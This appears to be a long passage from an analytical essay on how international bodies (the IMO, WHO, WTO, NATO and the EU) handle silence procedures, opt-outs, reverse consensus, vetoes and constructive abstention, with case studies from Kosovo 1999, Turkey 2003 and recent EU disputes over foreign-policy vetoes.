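The method has drawn opposition since the IMO tried to use it for a more political measure. In April 2025 its environment committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, which would put a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions by amending MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships. Under MARPOL, governments have ten months after adoption to object. Shortly before the final vote, expected that October, the United States asked the committee to require explicit acceptance instead, the trade newspaper Lloyd's List reported. Many states supported the idea, according to the shipping association BIMCO (2025), while others insisted that the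 IMO keep to its usual practice. In a later submission, quoted in Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework after formal submission*, the United States wrote that assuming states' support "is not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue".

The request was more about who has to act than about how many opponents it takes to block. According to ENGINE's *MEPC 84 ambition vs realism clash deepens net zero divide*, 108 countries have ratified the relevant part of MARPOL. Under tacit acceptance, objections from a third of them, 36 countries, would stop the framework. If explicit acceptance required two thirds, 72 countries would have to accept, so 37 could stop it by not responding.

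In October 2025 the committee adjourned for a year without adopting the framework. When its latest session ended on 4 December 2026, members had still not voted and were preparing a new legal text. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, said forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate the later work on guidelines and certification. A two-thirds majority could have adopted the framework and left the objectors to gather 36 objections, but members didn't want to use that power against a large and determined minority.

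### Opting out: the health regulations

Under the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's (WHO) rules against the international spread of disease, no number of objections can block an amendment once the World Health Assembly has adopted it. The amendment binds every party that doesn't reject it by a deadline. A party that rejects it stays under the old text.

Governments used to have 18 months to reject an amendment, and it took effect after 24 months. In 2022 they cut these periods to 10 and 12 months. The shorter periods came into force on 31 May 2024. The next day the Assembly adopted a much larger set of amendments, covering pandemic emergencies and access to medical products. WHO notified governments of these amendments on 19 September 2024, so the deadline for rejecting them was 19 July 2025.

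The United States rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations on 18 July. *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a press release from the US health department (HHS), points out that the amendments would otherwise have become binding even though the country was leaving WHO. The release also claims that they would let WHO order global lockdowns. That claim is hard to reconcile with the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*, which explains that WHO's emergency recommendations remain non-binding.

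Germany also rejected the amendments, though its government supported them. Germany needs a law to approve them, and the cabinet didn't adopt the bill until 16 July, three days before the deadline. If Germany had stayed silent, the amendments would have bound it before its parliament had voted. In all, eleven countries rejected the amendments, seven of them because they needed parliamentary approval first. Under the old rule, they would have had until March 2026 to decide.

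WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization*, issued after December 2025, counts 184 of 197 parties under the new text, and Germany is no longer among the exceptions. The remaining exceptions include Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, which had rejected only the shorter timetable of 2022. They kept the old 24 months, so the 2024 amendments were not due to take effect for them until 19 September 2026. Opting out lets members object without blocking a decision, but it can leave a body with several versions of its rules in force at once. That is tolerable for health reporting, but much less so for an organisation that has to run one budget or one machine.

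### Reverse consensus and the WTO's empty court

When one WTO member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel of experts writes a report, which takes legal effect once the members adopt it. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's forerunner, adoption needed a consensus in favour, so the losing side could block it. In 1989 the United States did so for several months after a panel found that a US import law discriminated against foreign goods. Other governments criticised the United States severely, according to SUNS (1989), a Geneva trade bulletin. That November the United States let the GATT Council adopt the report without joining the consensus, and said that changing the law was a separate matter.

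The WTO's founders reversed the default for adopting dispute reports. Under the rule that *Adoption and Implementation of Reports* (2012) calls negative consensus, members adopt a report unless there is a consensus against it. The winning party would have to join that consensus and has no reason to, so adoption is practically automatic.

The dispute rules use a milder version for setting up a panel. One objection can block a first request, as the American objection to Brazil's did on 24 November 2026. A second request succeeds unless every member agrees to refuse it, so a single objector can delay a panel by about a month.

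But reverse consensus applies to a panel report only if neither side appeals first, as USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) mentions in passing. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven judges who serve fixed terms. WTO members appoint the judges by ordinary consensus, so a seat stays empty if they don't agree. Howse's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* recounts that the first Trump administration blocked every replacement as judges retired, and that the Biden administration did not reverse this. According to EEAS's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), the WTO has not guaranteed a binding two-stage process since 11 December 2019.

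A party that loses a WTO dispute can now stall the panel's report by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. The United States did this in February 2026 with a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits, and at the same meeting it blocked a proposal from 130 countries to start filling the seats (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). By 24 November, 132 members had made the proposal for the 102nd time, and the United States had again refused (WTO, 2026, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*).

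The United States argues that the Appellate Body exceeded its powers by creating new rights and obligations, and cites 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Whether or not those examples are right, there was a structural problem. No government could block a ruling it thought wrong, but any government could still veto the appointment of judges. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* had warned in 2005 that weak political decision-making was strengthening the WTO's judges more than anyone had foreseen, and that this threatened their legitimacy.

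A drafter who makes one decision automatic therefore has to check every other decision it depends on. The WTO's members could have let judges stay in office until their successors arrived, or made a panel's report final whenever the Appellate Body could not sit. They are now discussing ways to make panel reports final, and some have agreed among themselves to use arbitration for appeals.

| Decision | What happens if nobody acts | What one objection does |
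| --- | --- | --- |
| Text under a silence procedure at NATO or the OSCE | The text passes | Stops it for everyone |
| SOLAS technical amendment, after the committee's vote | It takes effect | Exempts the objector |
| Health regulations amendment, after the Assembly adopts it | It takes effect | Exempts the objector |
| WTO panel report that nobody appeals | Members adopt it | Nothing |
| Seat on the WTO's Appellate Body | The seat stays empty | Keeps it empty |

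### Is silence consent?

The American complaint about the shipping rules, that nobody should assume a government's support, applies to silence procedures in general. An unanswered message may mean that a government agrees, or that its small staff was too busy to reply.

The model gives an idea of which members a silence procedure hurts most. Suppose the nine-member body puts 200 texts a year under silence. A member that misses 10% of deadlines will fail to send about one real objection a year. A well-staffed ministry that misses 2% will lose about one every five years, while a tiny delegation that misses 30% will lose about three a year, 15 times as many, even though the same rule applies to both.

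Besides overload, a government may fail to object to a text it has read in time and dislikes because it fears the reaction. The GATT case of 1989 suggests that such pressure can move even the United States, so it presumably works on small states that need their partners' goodwill. Countries like Germany also face a constitutional difficulty, because on some subjects the government can't consent without its parliament, either by silence or explicitly.

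Defenders can reply that consensus in a meeting room also depends on nobody speaking up. This answers the point about pressure fairly well, since a delegate facing eight impatient colleagues across a table feels at least as much pressure as one writing an email. It doesn't answer the point about overload, because a delegate in the room knows that a decision is about to be made.

Another reply is that members agreed to the procedure, and at the OSCE they agree to it again each time it is used. Their agreement makes the result legitimate, as an election is legitimate even for those who voted for the loser. It doesn't show that every member likes the text, so officials shouldn't present a text that passed in silence as if nine governments had endorsed it.

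The best reply is that a body has to give silence some meaning, and reading it as refusal can be just as wrong as reading it as consent. The six rounds of SOLAS amendments are good evidence, because governments that had failed to accept them for years put them all into the new convention of 1974. But few governments opposed those technical rules, so the example is weak evidence about contested ones. The health regulations were more contested, and eleven governments rejected the text, though they had ten months to do so. Nobody knows how many of the 184 parties under the new rules had studied them.

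The procedure is still unfair to a member that notices a problem a day late. Under the OSCE rules, the body that took a decision can amend or overrule it only by consensus, so the late member needs the agreement of everyone who was content with the result. A drafter could give late members a week to put a decision back on the agenda by objecting in writing, as long as nobody has acted on it yet. The rules could also count a member's silence as agreement only once its delegation has confirmed receiving the text, and cap the number of texts under silence at any one time.

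## What happens when a member disagrees: Kosovo 1999 and Turkey 2003

Under a silence procedure, a text can pass because a government wasn't paying attention. A government that has read the text and dislikes it can let the deadline pass, warn the chair beforehand that it will object, or break silence.

A government that lets the deadline pass does little harm to its relations with the other members, because they get their decision. But it can lose support at home if voters oppose the policy and notice that their government could have stopped it.

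A warning is the easiest way to stop a text, because the chair will often rewrite it or never circulate it, and the public may not hear about it. In late 2001 one ally blocked a proposal for NATO's military staff to plan support for humanitarian relief in Afghanistan. Michel, writing almost two years later, says only that it was not the United States. The other members know who objected, though, and may remember it when that government next needs a favour. The chair can also circulate the text anyway to see whether the government will formally object.

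Breaking silence puts the objection in writing, and if the press is following the dispute, the objector's name is unlikely to stay secret. When three allies broke silence in February 2003, the US defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, called the veto a "disgrace", according to PBS (2003). An objection can be popular at home, so a government whose voters dislike a policy has the most to gain from breaking silence. The Greek government was in that position in 1999 and stayed silent.

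### Greece and the Kosovo air campaign

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces' attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia. No UN Security Council resolution authorized the bombing, because Russia had signalled that it would veto one. Michel cites polls in which about 95% of Greeks opposed the intervention, and *European social democracy and the Kosovo war* describes it as more unpopular in Greece than anywhere else in Europe.

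Before the strikes, the Irish Times' *Greece is expected to back* reported that Athens firmly opposed military intervention but would probably not break with its partners. The government of Costas Simitis did not break silence on the Council's key decisions, and it kept Greek forces out of combat. Salon (1999) reported that April that Greek officials were quietly attending all of NATO's strategy meetings.

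The government could do this because NATO never asked for its explicit approval. If all 19 ambassadors had had to vote, Simitis would have had to either endorse the bombing against the wishes of nearly the whole country or vote against it. Michel thinks the government might have given in to pressure to vote no, which could have made it easier for one or two other reluctant allies to do the same. Nobody can test that, but the incentives support his view. Under consensus, Simitis could truthfully tell Greeks that the government opposed the war and tell the allies that it had not stood in their way.

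Greece could also stay silent more easily because an ally that lets a NATO operation go ahead has no firm obligation to join it. If silence had committed Greek pilots to fly missions over Serbia, the government would have found it much harder to stay silent.

Silence didn't hide the government's role from the public. Salon described daily demonstrations at a Greek port and public outrage at the gap between what Simitis said and what the government signed. In the European Parliament elections that June, the governing party came second with 32.9% of the vote, and three left-wing parties that had opposed its support for the war together took about 20%. The World Socialist Web Site (1999), an outlet hostile to the bombing, attributed the result to the war. The war is probably only part of the explanation, since governing parties often do badly in European elections, and Simitis's party narrowly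 won the general election the following April.

NATO's Secretary General, Javier Solana, helped reluctant governments stay quiet. According to Michel, Solana wrote up the Council's debates as a "summary of discussions", which avoided singling out any ally. The Council often kept matters away from its committees and usually decided within 48 hours. It also delegated to Solana the power to start, suspend or end the first phase of strikes, so the governments didn't have to approve each step.

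Gallis reports that the need for consensus still delayed the strikes for a number of days while civilians were dying in Kosovo, and that officials involved thought consensus mattered more than speed. Critics in the US Congress complained that every government had to approve each bombing target, but Gallis found that the Council approved only the move from one phase of the campaign to the next. The Pentagon, the White House and the British government did most to delay attacks on the more sensitive targets, so changing the Council's decision rule would not have removed those delays.

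### Turkey, February 2003

Four years later, Solana's successor, George Robertson, used a silence procedure for nearly the opposite purpose, to make unwilling governments declare themselves.

The United States was preparing to invade Iraq, and Turkey, the only ally that bordered Iraq, feared retaliation. In mid-January the United States asked NATO for a package of measures, some of which had little to do with Turkey. Belgium, France, Germany and, at first, Luxembourg resisted. They accepted that they had to defend Turkey, but argued that planning to do so while the UN Security Council was still debating would signal that war was inevitable. RFE/RL (2003), a broadcaster funded by the US government, reported that the United States first had to drop requests for NATO to prepare for peacekeeping in Iraq and to lend equipment to allies that joined the war. So the objections changed the text before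 anyone circulated it under silence.

On Thursday 6 February the Council debated the issue again but reached no conclusion. Robertson then sent every government a letter containing a set of planning decisions, with a deadline of Monday 10 February. Robertson (2003), in *North Atlantic Council meeting*, told reporters that the allies disagreed only about when to plan. The allies had been arguing for three weeks, so their ministries did not need the weekend to study the matter. RFE/RL presented the letter as an attempt to bring the dispute to a head.

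On Monday morning Belgium, France and Germany broke silence. The same morning Turkey became the first ally to formally invoke NATO's Article 4, which lets an ally that feels threatened call for consultations. Accounts differ on the sequence. In Michel's, Turkey asked first and Robertson circulated the text afterwards. But NATO's *Consultations on measures to protect Turkey* (2003), a day-by-day record, and RFE/RL's report from that Monday both date the silence procedure to 6 February, before Turkey's request. The order matters because the three first blocked a text that came from an American proposal, and within hours were refusing a formal request from a threatened ally, which was harder to defend.

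The US ambassador, Nicholas Burns, said NATO faced a "crisis of credibility". Robertson declined to blame anyone, but his remark that 16 countries agreed made it easy to see how isolated the other three were. That afternoon General Harald Kujat, the German chairman of NATO's Military Committee, briefed the Council on the threat to Turkey.

The Council met for 20 minutes on Tuesday evening and made no progress. On Wednesday morning Robertson made a new proposal limited to Turkey's defence. By then the United States had dropped its requests to move some of its troops from the Balkans closer to Iraq and to strengthen security at its bases in Europe. Ambassadors called the proposal a sound basis for talks, but by that evening the three governments had not changed their positions.

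On Saturday 15 February Belgium's prime minister, Guy Verhofstadt, set out terms for a compromise. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, the text had to say that:

- the help was purely defensive;
- it did not imply that NATO would take part in military action;
- the allies would keep following the debate in the Security Council.

On Sunday Robertson concluded that the Council could make no further progress. The allies moved the question to the Defence Planning Committee, which included every ally except France. Germany dropped its objection, but Belgium held out through 13 hours of talks. Late that night the committee asked the military authorities for advice on sending early-warning aircraft (AWACS), missile defences, and protection against chemical and biological weapons.

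Belgium had wanted to link any deployment to events at the UN. The United States and others refused on principle to tie NATO's decisions to another organisation, according to CBS News' *Deadlock Broken, NATO To Defend Turkey*. NATO's *Decision Sheet of the Defence Planning Committee* (2003) reflects the compromise by supporting UN efforts to find a peaceful solution and stating that the decision "relates only to the defence of Turkey".

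The committee authorised the deployment itself on 19 February. Diplomats told Zee News, an Indian broadcaster, that the United States and some others then sought a statement from all 19 allies welcoming the decision. They gave up when France would agree only to "take note" of it.

Breaking silence delayed the planning by six days, from 10 to 16 February, though the whole argument lasted about a month. The first two AWACS aircraft deployed on 26 February and three Dutch Patriot missile batteries on 1 March (NATO 2022). The invasion of Iraq began on 20 March, so the delay apparently did little military harm. The political harm was greater, although Robertson described it as damage above the waterline.

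### Why changing the forum worked

The Defence Planning Committee also decided by consensus, so Germany and Belgium could each still veto the decision. Moving the question there excluded only France, but its absence made the other two reconsider. Gallis reports that Germany was willing to help Turkey and that Belgium gave way once it was isolated. If either had been as determined as France, the move would have failed. Belgium used its veto to get the UN wording, so even an isolated member kept some bargaining power.

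The allies also had a suitable body ready. France had given up its seat on the committee when it left NATO's integrated military structure in 1966, so the others did not have to exclude it. They had used the committee for defence matters ever since, including to get round French objections during the 1991 Gulf War. But in 1992 the committee passed a naval operation in the Adriatic to the Council so that France could take part.

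France's consent to the move was essential. According to NATO's account, the committee took up the matter "with the concurrence of all member countries". The move let France keep its position on Iraq without blocking Turkey's defence indefinitely. But, as Gallis notes, it also raised the question of whether the United States and others were trying to avoid or weaken the principle of consensus.

France might also have gained little by holding out, because the other allies could have helped Turkey without NATO. Rumsfeld said they would if necessary, and Germany had already agreed to send Patriot missiles through the Netherlands. But the missiles needed a link to NATO's radar network to be effective, and the AWACS aircraft belonged to the alliance, so the allies still had good reason to seek a joint decision.

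NATO can't repeat the manoeuvre. France rejoined the military structure in 2009. NATO's *Committees* (2024) records that the alliance dissolved the Defence Planning Committee in its June 2010 reform and gave its functions to the Council. France is still outside the Nuclear Planning Group, but that body deals only with nuclear policy.

The same limits would apply in a body of nine. If state F objects and the other eight then propose a new committee without F, F can object to the committee too. The founders would therefore have to create the committee in advance, and F would have to choose not to join it or later agree to let it take the decision.

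### Spain's objection in 2025

Spain objected before the final text went to the allies' leaders, and it won a change of wording. At their summit in The Hague on 24 and 25 June 2025, NATO leaders were to adopt a target of spending 5% of national income on defence and related security by 2035. On 19 June the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, wrote to the Secretary General, Mark Rutte, rejecting the target. The draft declaration's "we commit" then became "Allies commit", and Spain accepted the text.

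Sánchez told Spaniards that 2.1% would be enough to meet the country's military obligations, while Rutte insisted that NATO had no opt-outs. As with Greece, the procedure let each side describe the outcome in its own way. Spain still drew criticism abroad because Sánchez had made the objection public, and President Trump threatened to make Spain pay twice as much through trade. The vague wording also left the allies without agreement on what Spain had promised to spend.

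### The Senate's complaint and the defence of consensus

The US Senate took up the Turkish dispute in May 2003, as it prepared to approve seven new NATO members. Senator Jack Reed called the consensus rule "antiquated" and wanted to eliminate it. John Warner and Carl Levin proposed a milder, non-binding amendment urging the president to raise the rule in the North Atlantic Council within 18 months, along with a possible process for suspending undemocratic members (Congressional Record, 2003). The Senate approved the enlargement with this amendment by 96 votes to 0.

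Part of Levin's argument was that more members mean more possible objectors. In the earlier crude illustration, where each member has a 5% chance of objecting, going from 19 members to 26 would cut the share of texts that pass from about 38% to 26%. Warner cited Kosovo and Turkey as evidence that consensus was already becoming harder to reach.

Joseph Biden and Richard Lugar defended the rule, citing testimony from Robertson and Secretary of State Colin Powell's argument that the United States also needed its veto. Robertson had asked whether Americans wanted to risk being dragged into a war by other countries' votes. Bruce Jackson, who led a lobby group for NATO enlargement, wrote that the rule favored the United States because only it could consistently produce unanimous outcomes.

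Some of the defence was too optimistic. Biden said NATO had gone over to the Defence Planning Committee "effortlessly", but the talks lasted 13 hours. He also quoted Robertson as saying that no country had ever used its veto, although three countries had broken silence three months earlier. Robertson may have meant that no country had blocked a decision for good.

Michel's defence is stronger because it also includes a remedy. The three governments had blocked planning, which would not have committed anyone to act. Under one of Michel's options, the Council would automatically approve a threatened ally's request for planning unless all the other allies agreed to refuse it. This rule, called reverse consensus, would have settled the Turkish request at once. The allies would still need consensus to carry out any plan. An ally might use the rule to request provocative plans against a neighbour,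 but Michel knew of no frivolous request in NATO's history.

Another option was to give NATO's top commander in Europe standing authority to prepare plans. NATO has moved some way towards this by agreeing new regional defence plans in 2023. According to the FOI memo, these plans, together with enhanced powers for the commander, should go a long way towards preventing delays like the one in 2003.

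Planning in advance doesn't help if a member refuses to let the alliance act on the plans. In the Atlantic Council's *NATO's decision process has an Achilles' heel* (2024), three former US and British officials, Eric Edelman, David Manning and Franklin Miller, imagine Russia seizing a city in a NATO country while one ally with close ties to Moscow blocks collective defence. They want a majority vote for such cases. The danger is real, but the 2003 dispute is weak evidence for majority voting, because the allies agreed throughout that they had to defend Turkey.

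### What the chair can do after an objection

When a member objects, the chair usually revises the text and circulates it again. This works if the objection is to something the chair can change. Robertson's narrower proposal of 12 February failed because the objection was mostly to the timing, but three days later Belgium set conditions that the chair could write into a draft. The chair should therefore find out what wording the objector would accept before starting another silence period. A second broken silence would draw attention to the split and leave fewer ways to back down.

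Smaller objections may not require changing the text. *To Protect the Pledge* reports that experts advising NATO in 2010 recommended ways for allies to register concerns on less vital questions without vetoing a decision.

Changing the forum can work if another body already has authority over the subject and the most determined objector isn't in it. Biden described a bolder approach, in which Joseph Luns, a former Secretary General, once declared his own decision final unless all the allies opposed it. Biden gave no date or details, and Michel says a Secretary General can't overrule an ally, so a chair shouldn't count on this precedent.

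Escalation means taking the dispute to ministers or heads of government, or raising the political stakes as Turkey did by invoking Article 4. Ministers can trade concessions that ambassadors can't, and a delegate following old instructions may get new ones. But no higher authority can impose an answer on a consensus body, and publicity makes it harder for a government to give way. Some diplomats and observers blamed the publicity in 2003 on Robertson's insistence on a Council decision. Solana's private summaries suited Greece, which wanted to avoid a confrontation, but might not have moved France, which was prepared to have one.

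The chair can also drop the text, which is reasonable when members can act on their own, as they could with part of Turkey's defence, or when the lack of a decision has little effect. But if a joint AI lab needed its owners' agreement for an emergency halt, a chair who dropped the proposal would in effect side with the objector.

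## Letting a dissenting member stand aside

A chair can also ask an objecting member to stand aside. The others then adopt the decision and carry it out, while the objector takes no part and keeps its position on record. The EU has a formal version for foreign policy, called constructive abstention. Its governments have also improvised, for example by issuing statements in the name of 26 of the 27 members.

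### Constructive abstention

EU members decide foreign and security policy by unanimity, but an abstention doesn't count as a vote against. A member that simply abstains lets the decision pass and still has to apply it. Article 31(1) of the Treaty on European Union also lets a member abstain with a formal declaration, in which case it doesn't have to apply the decision. *Abstention, constructive (positive abstention)*, a glossary entry on the EU's legal website, EUR-Lex, gives the example of a proposal to condemn a non-EU country's actions.

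The abstainer accepts obligations in return. It acknowledges that the decision commits the EU, so its government can't tell outsiders that the EU has no position. It must also avoid anything likely to conflict with or impede the other members' action. If the Council sends a police mission abroad, an abstainer needn't contribute police, but it can't encourage the host government to expel the mission. The other members must respect the abstainer's position, and the abstainer doesn't have to give reasons.

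Under Article 41, a member that made a declaration doesn't have to help pay for operations with military or defence implications. Every member contributes to the EU's common budget, which normally funds civilian missions, so an abstainer still pays part of the cost of one it declined to join.

The decision fails if the members that stand aside by making declarations are at least a third of the membership and have at least a third of the population. With 27 members, that means at least nine governments representing about 150 million of the EU's roughly 450 million people. Requiring both conditions makes the limit harder to reach.

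| Members that abstain with a declaration | Number | Share of EU population | Result if nobody votes against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, France and Italy | 3 | about 47% | Adopted |
| The nine smallest members | 9 | about 4% | Adopted |
| Every member except the six largest | 21 | about 30% | Adopted |
| Germany, France and the seven smallest | 9 | about 36% | Not adopted |

In the third row, six governments could commit the whole EU, though this is unlikely because any of the other 21 could vote no instead of abstaining. The Jacques Delors Institute's *The European treaties offer untapped opportunities to overcome deadlocks* (2026) calls the limit a kind of "super-qualified majority" of 18 states with two thirds of the population. The treaty requires less than that, since a decision can fall short on one of the two measures and still pass. The comparison with majority voting is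 also misleading because one vote against still defeats a decision that the other 26 support.

### How governments have used it

The EU treaties have allowed constructive abstention since 1999, but members have rarely used it, according to Pirozzi's *Shadows of Unanimity* (2026), a brief for the Italian think tank IAI.

Cyprus abstained with a declaration in February 2008, when the EU Council was setting up EULEX, a mission of police, judges and prosecutors in Kosovo. Kosovo declared independence from Serbia that month, and Cyprus, which has its own breakaway territory in the north, opposed the secession. Greece, Romania, Slovakia and Spain, which have not recognised Kosovo either, let the mission through without a declaration. EULEX didn't need Cypriot police officers, so the abstention made almost no difference to the other members.

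After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU agreed to pay for weapons through the European Peace Facility, a fund outside the common budget. The first package was 450 million euros for weapons and 50 million for non-lethal supplies. Austria, Ireland and Malta, which are militarily neutral, abstained on the weapons. Under the fund's rules, a member that abstains has to contribute more to the non-lethal supplies instead. A government therefore can't save money by abstaining, and the others don't have to wonder whether that is its motive.

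In October 2022 Hungary abstained from a mission to train Ukrainian soldiers, which went ahead mostly in Poland and Germany. From May 2023 it blocked a 500 million euro payment from the Peace Facility, after Ukraine listed a Hungarian bank among companies it accused of sponsoring the war. Abstaining was enough to keep Hungarian soldiers out of the war, but Hungary blocked the payment because it wanted concessions from Ukraine.

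A member can often gain more by vetoing than by abstaining, which probably explains much of why members rarely stand aside. In 2022 Hungary held up a package of EU sanctions until the other members dropped Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, from the list. Euronews (2023) also reports that Cyprus blocked sanctions on Belarus in September 2020 because of an unrelated dispute with Turkey. Cyprus didn't object to the sanctions themselves, so standing aside would have gained it nothing.

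Governments with mild objections have little use for constructive abstention either, because they can let a text pass and say nothing, as Greece did at NATO in 1999. The device suits a government that needs to show its voters or courts that it took no part, but doesn't want to stop the others.

NATO has no such rule, but in June 2024 its Secretary General, Jens Stoltenberg, negotiated something similar with Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán. Hungary agreed not to block the alliance's support for Ukraine, and in exchange it would not have to provide personnel or money.

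### Statements in the name of 26

The European Council, where the leaders of the 27 members meet, normally adopts its conclusions by consensus. In March 2025 Hungary's Viktor Orbán refused to accept a text on Ukraine. The others published it as a separate document stating that 26 leaders firmly supported it, and they did the same at later summits. EU foreign ministers had already used the format in February 2024, when all but Hungary's called for a humanitarian pause in Gaza.

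Below the level of leaders, Kaja Kallas, the EU's High Representative for foreign policy, handles this problem as chair of the foreign ministers' meetings. She can issue a declaration "on behalf of the EU" only if all members agree, and governments often clear these texts through COREU, the message network on which the presidency can use a silence procedure. If one government objects, she can still publish a statement in her own name, and Euronews (2026) reports that she has sometimes had to. The two kinds of statement look alike to most readers, but they carry different weight.

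| Text | Who has to agree | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Council decision on foreign policy | Nobody votes against | Commits the EU and binds every member except declared abstainers |
| Declaration on behalf of the EU | Nobody objects | States the EU's position |
| Statement by 26 members | Those 26 | States the position of those 26 |
| High Representative's own statement | No member | States the High Representative's position |

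A statement by 26 members can't impose or renew sanctions, launch an EU mission or advance a candidate's membership talks. The 26 can promise only what each of them could do alone, such as sending weapons from its own stocks. Sometimes a statement is enough. In August 2025, three days before President Trump met Vladimir Putin in Alaska, 26 leaders declared that the path to peace could not be decided without Ukraine. They wanted both presidents to hear this before the meeting, and Hungary's signature would have added little.

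The format reveals who objected, since anyone can work out which member is missing, whereas NATO by custom does not name objectors in public. Being identified hurts a government that cares about its reputation among the others, but it may have helped Orbán, who was presenting himself to Hungarian voters as the leader who stood up to Brussels.

Kallas told Euronews in April 2026 that when 26 countries want something and one does not, "we end up doing what that one country wants". The problem has continued since Orbán lost power that month. All 27 countries were united in supporting Ukraine at the June summit, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Letter to Ms. Kaja Kallas* (2026). But in late August Slovenia blocked a joint statement criticising Israeli settlement plans in the West Bank, as Euractiv's *Les Allemands proposent un plan à l'UE pour contourner les vetos nationaux* (2026)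 reported.

### The letter of eleven governments

A few days later eleven governments wrote to Kallas to demand an end to "obstructive" vetoes. They were Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden. Liboreiro (2026), in *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy*, first reported the letter for Euronews on 1 September, the day before foreign ministers discussed how the EU makes foreign policy at an informal meeting in Ireland. The eleven promised to keep seeking consensus wherever possible, but warned that if it prevented action the EU would have "legitimacy but no strength". They set out five principles:

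1. Members should respect the treaties' principles of sincere cooperation and mutual solidarity.
2. They should use constructive abstention more often, in place of vetoes.
3. They should not link foreign policy decisions to "substantially unrelated" matters.
4. They should explore the options in the existing treaties for moving from unanimity to qualified majority.
5. A government that invokes vital national reasons to stop a majority decision should explain them in detail.

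Accounts of the fifth principle differ. Liboreiro describes it as a condition for blocking the move to majority voting. ANSA's *Eleven EU countries propose a 'handbook' for overcoming veto in foreign policy*, which is based on the document itself, describes it as a condition for stopping an individual decision due to be taken by majority. The second version matches Article 31(2), which already allows a member to prevent such a vote "for vital and stated reasons of national policy". The High Representative then looks for a solution the member can accept. If there is none, the Council may, by qualified majority, refer the matter to the European Council, which decides unanimously.

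The third principle targets hostage taking, which constructive abstention can't solve, but nobody has the authority to enforce the principle. With few exceptions, the EU's Court of Justice has no jurisdiction over foreign policy, and a government that wants to trade one matter for another can usually find a reason to object to the text. The demand for early and detailed reasons is more useful, because the chair would learn sooner whether an objector wants a change of wording or a favour.

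ANSA lists sixteen governments that received the letter without signing it: Italy, Poland, Ireland, Portugal, Greece, Cyprus, Malta, the three Baltic states, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Slovakia, Slovenia and the Czech Republic. Most are small or mid-sized, but Italy and Poland are among the EU's five largest members. Italy and Slovenia had belonged to the group behind the campaign, which seven governments, including Slovenia, described to their colleagues in the Council of the EU's *QMV in CFSP* (2025). The group was founded in May 2023 and had twelve members in July 2025. A year later, under a new prime minister, Slovenia was itself blocking a joint text.

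Malta made the case for keeping consensus in *Malta defends consensus decision-making as Europe's best response* (2026), a press release from its foreign ministry. The minister, Chris Fearne, argued that the EU could act faster by preparing common positions earlier, without weakening any member's role. He also called for EU action against trade with illegal Israeli settlements, though vetoes were among the obstacles to such action.

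Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional lawyers, published the opposite argument, that unanimity protects small members less than they think. In practice, large members get the EU to respect their sensitive interests, while small ones come under pressure to give in. That is probably true of open vetoes. But a small government also benefits from a veto it never uses, when the others rewrite a draft because they know it could object.

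### Why unanimity guards itself

The eleven can't abolish vetoes by themselves. Article 31(3), the passerelle or "footbridge" clause, lets the European Council move parts of foreign policy to qualified majority voting, but only by unanimous decision. EUalive's *Ending the EU foreign-policy veto remains a mirage in the desert* (2026) concludes that the governments that gain most from the veto have no incentive to give it up. It also says, wrongly, that a national parliament could stop the switch. That power comes from a different clause of the treaty.

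The objection is weaker against Article 31(2), which already lets the Council decide by majority in four cases. It can do so when it implements an earlier decision, appoints a special representative, acts on a proposal the High Representative made at the European Council's specific request, or acts on a European Council decision about the EU's strategic interests. In the last two cases, all the leaders have to agree only once, on a general aim, rather than on every measure. A reluctant leader may find that easier to accept, particularly since the government can still invoke vital national reasons later. Neither route covers decisions with military or defence implications.

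Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, wanted governments to use the passerelle immediately after Orbán's defeat in April, before another government with the same tactics came to power. Table.Media's *Why there will be no end to the unanimity requirement* (2026) reported within days that smaller members were resisting. At the press conference after the September meeting (EEAS, *Informal meeting of Foreign Affairs Ministers (GYMNICH)*, 2026), Kallas called for more use of constructive abstention, "so that you do not veto, but let others move". She announced no decision on voting rules, and governments had apparently not made one by early December 2026. A single member could still block most foreign policy decisions.

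### When the others can go ahead alone

A right to stand aside suits decisions that the other members can carry out without the objector's help and that won't harm the objector. The Kosovo mission and the training of Ukrainian soldiers met both conditions because other members supplied the people and the places. Decisions that depend on shared money or premises, or that produce one result for everybody, usually don't meet them.

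In December 2025, EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine 90 billion euros, and Hungary and its partners chose not to object. *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto*, from IEP@BU, a research institute at Bocconi University, took this as a sign that obstruction was no longer worthwhile. As Pirozzi recounts, the willing members then used enhanced cooperation, a procedure that lets at least nine members use the EU's institutions without the rest. They adopted the loan's rules on 24 February 2026. But Hungary could still veto the guarantee behind the loan, because the EU budget was to back the borrowing, and this required a unanimous amendment to the regulation on the EU's long-term budget. Hungary blocked the amendment over damage to the Druzhba pipeline, which carried Russian oil to it. The Council adopted the amendment only on 23 April, after Orbán had lost the election.

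Standing aside may not protect a member that hosts the shared premises or assets, as Belgium's objection in 2025 shows. The European Commission had proposed lending Ukraine money against frozen Russian state assets, most of which sit at Euroclear, a financial company in Brussels. Belgium feared having to bear the loss if Russia sued or retaliated. Abstaining wouldn't have removed that risk, because the assets would still have been in Brussels. EU leaders chose joint borrowing instead.

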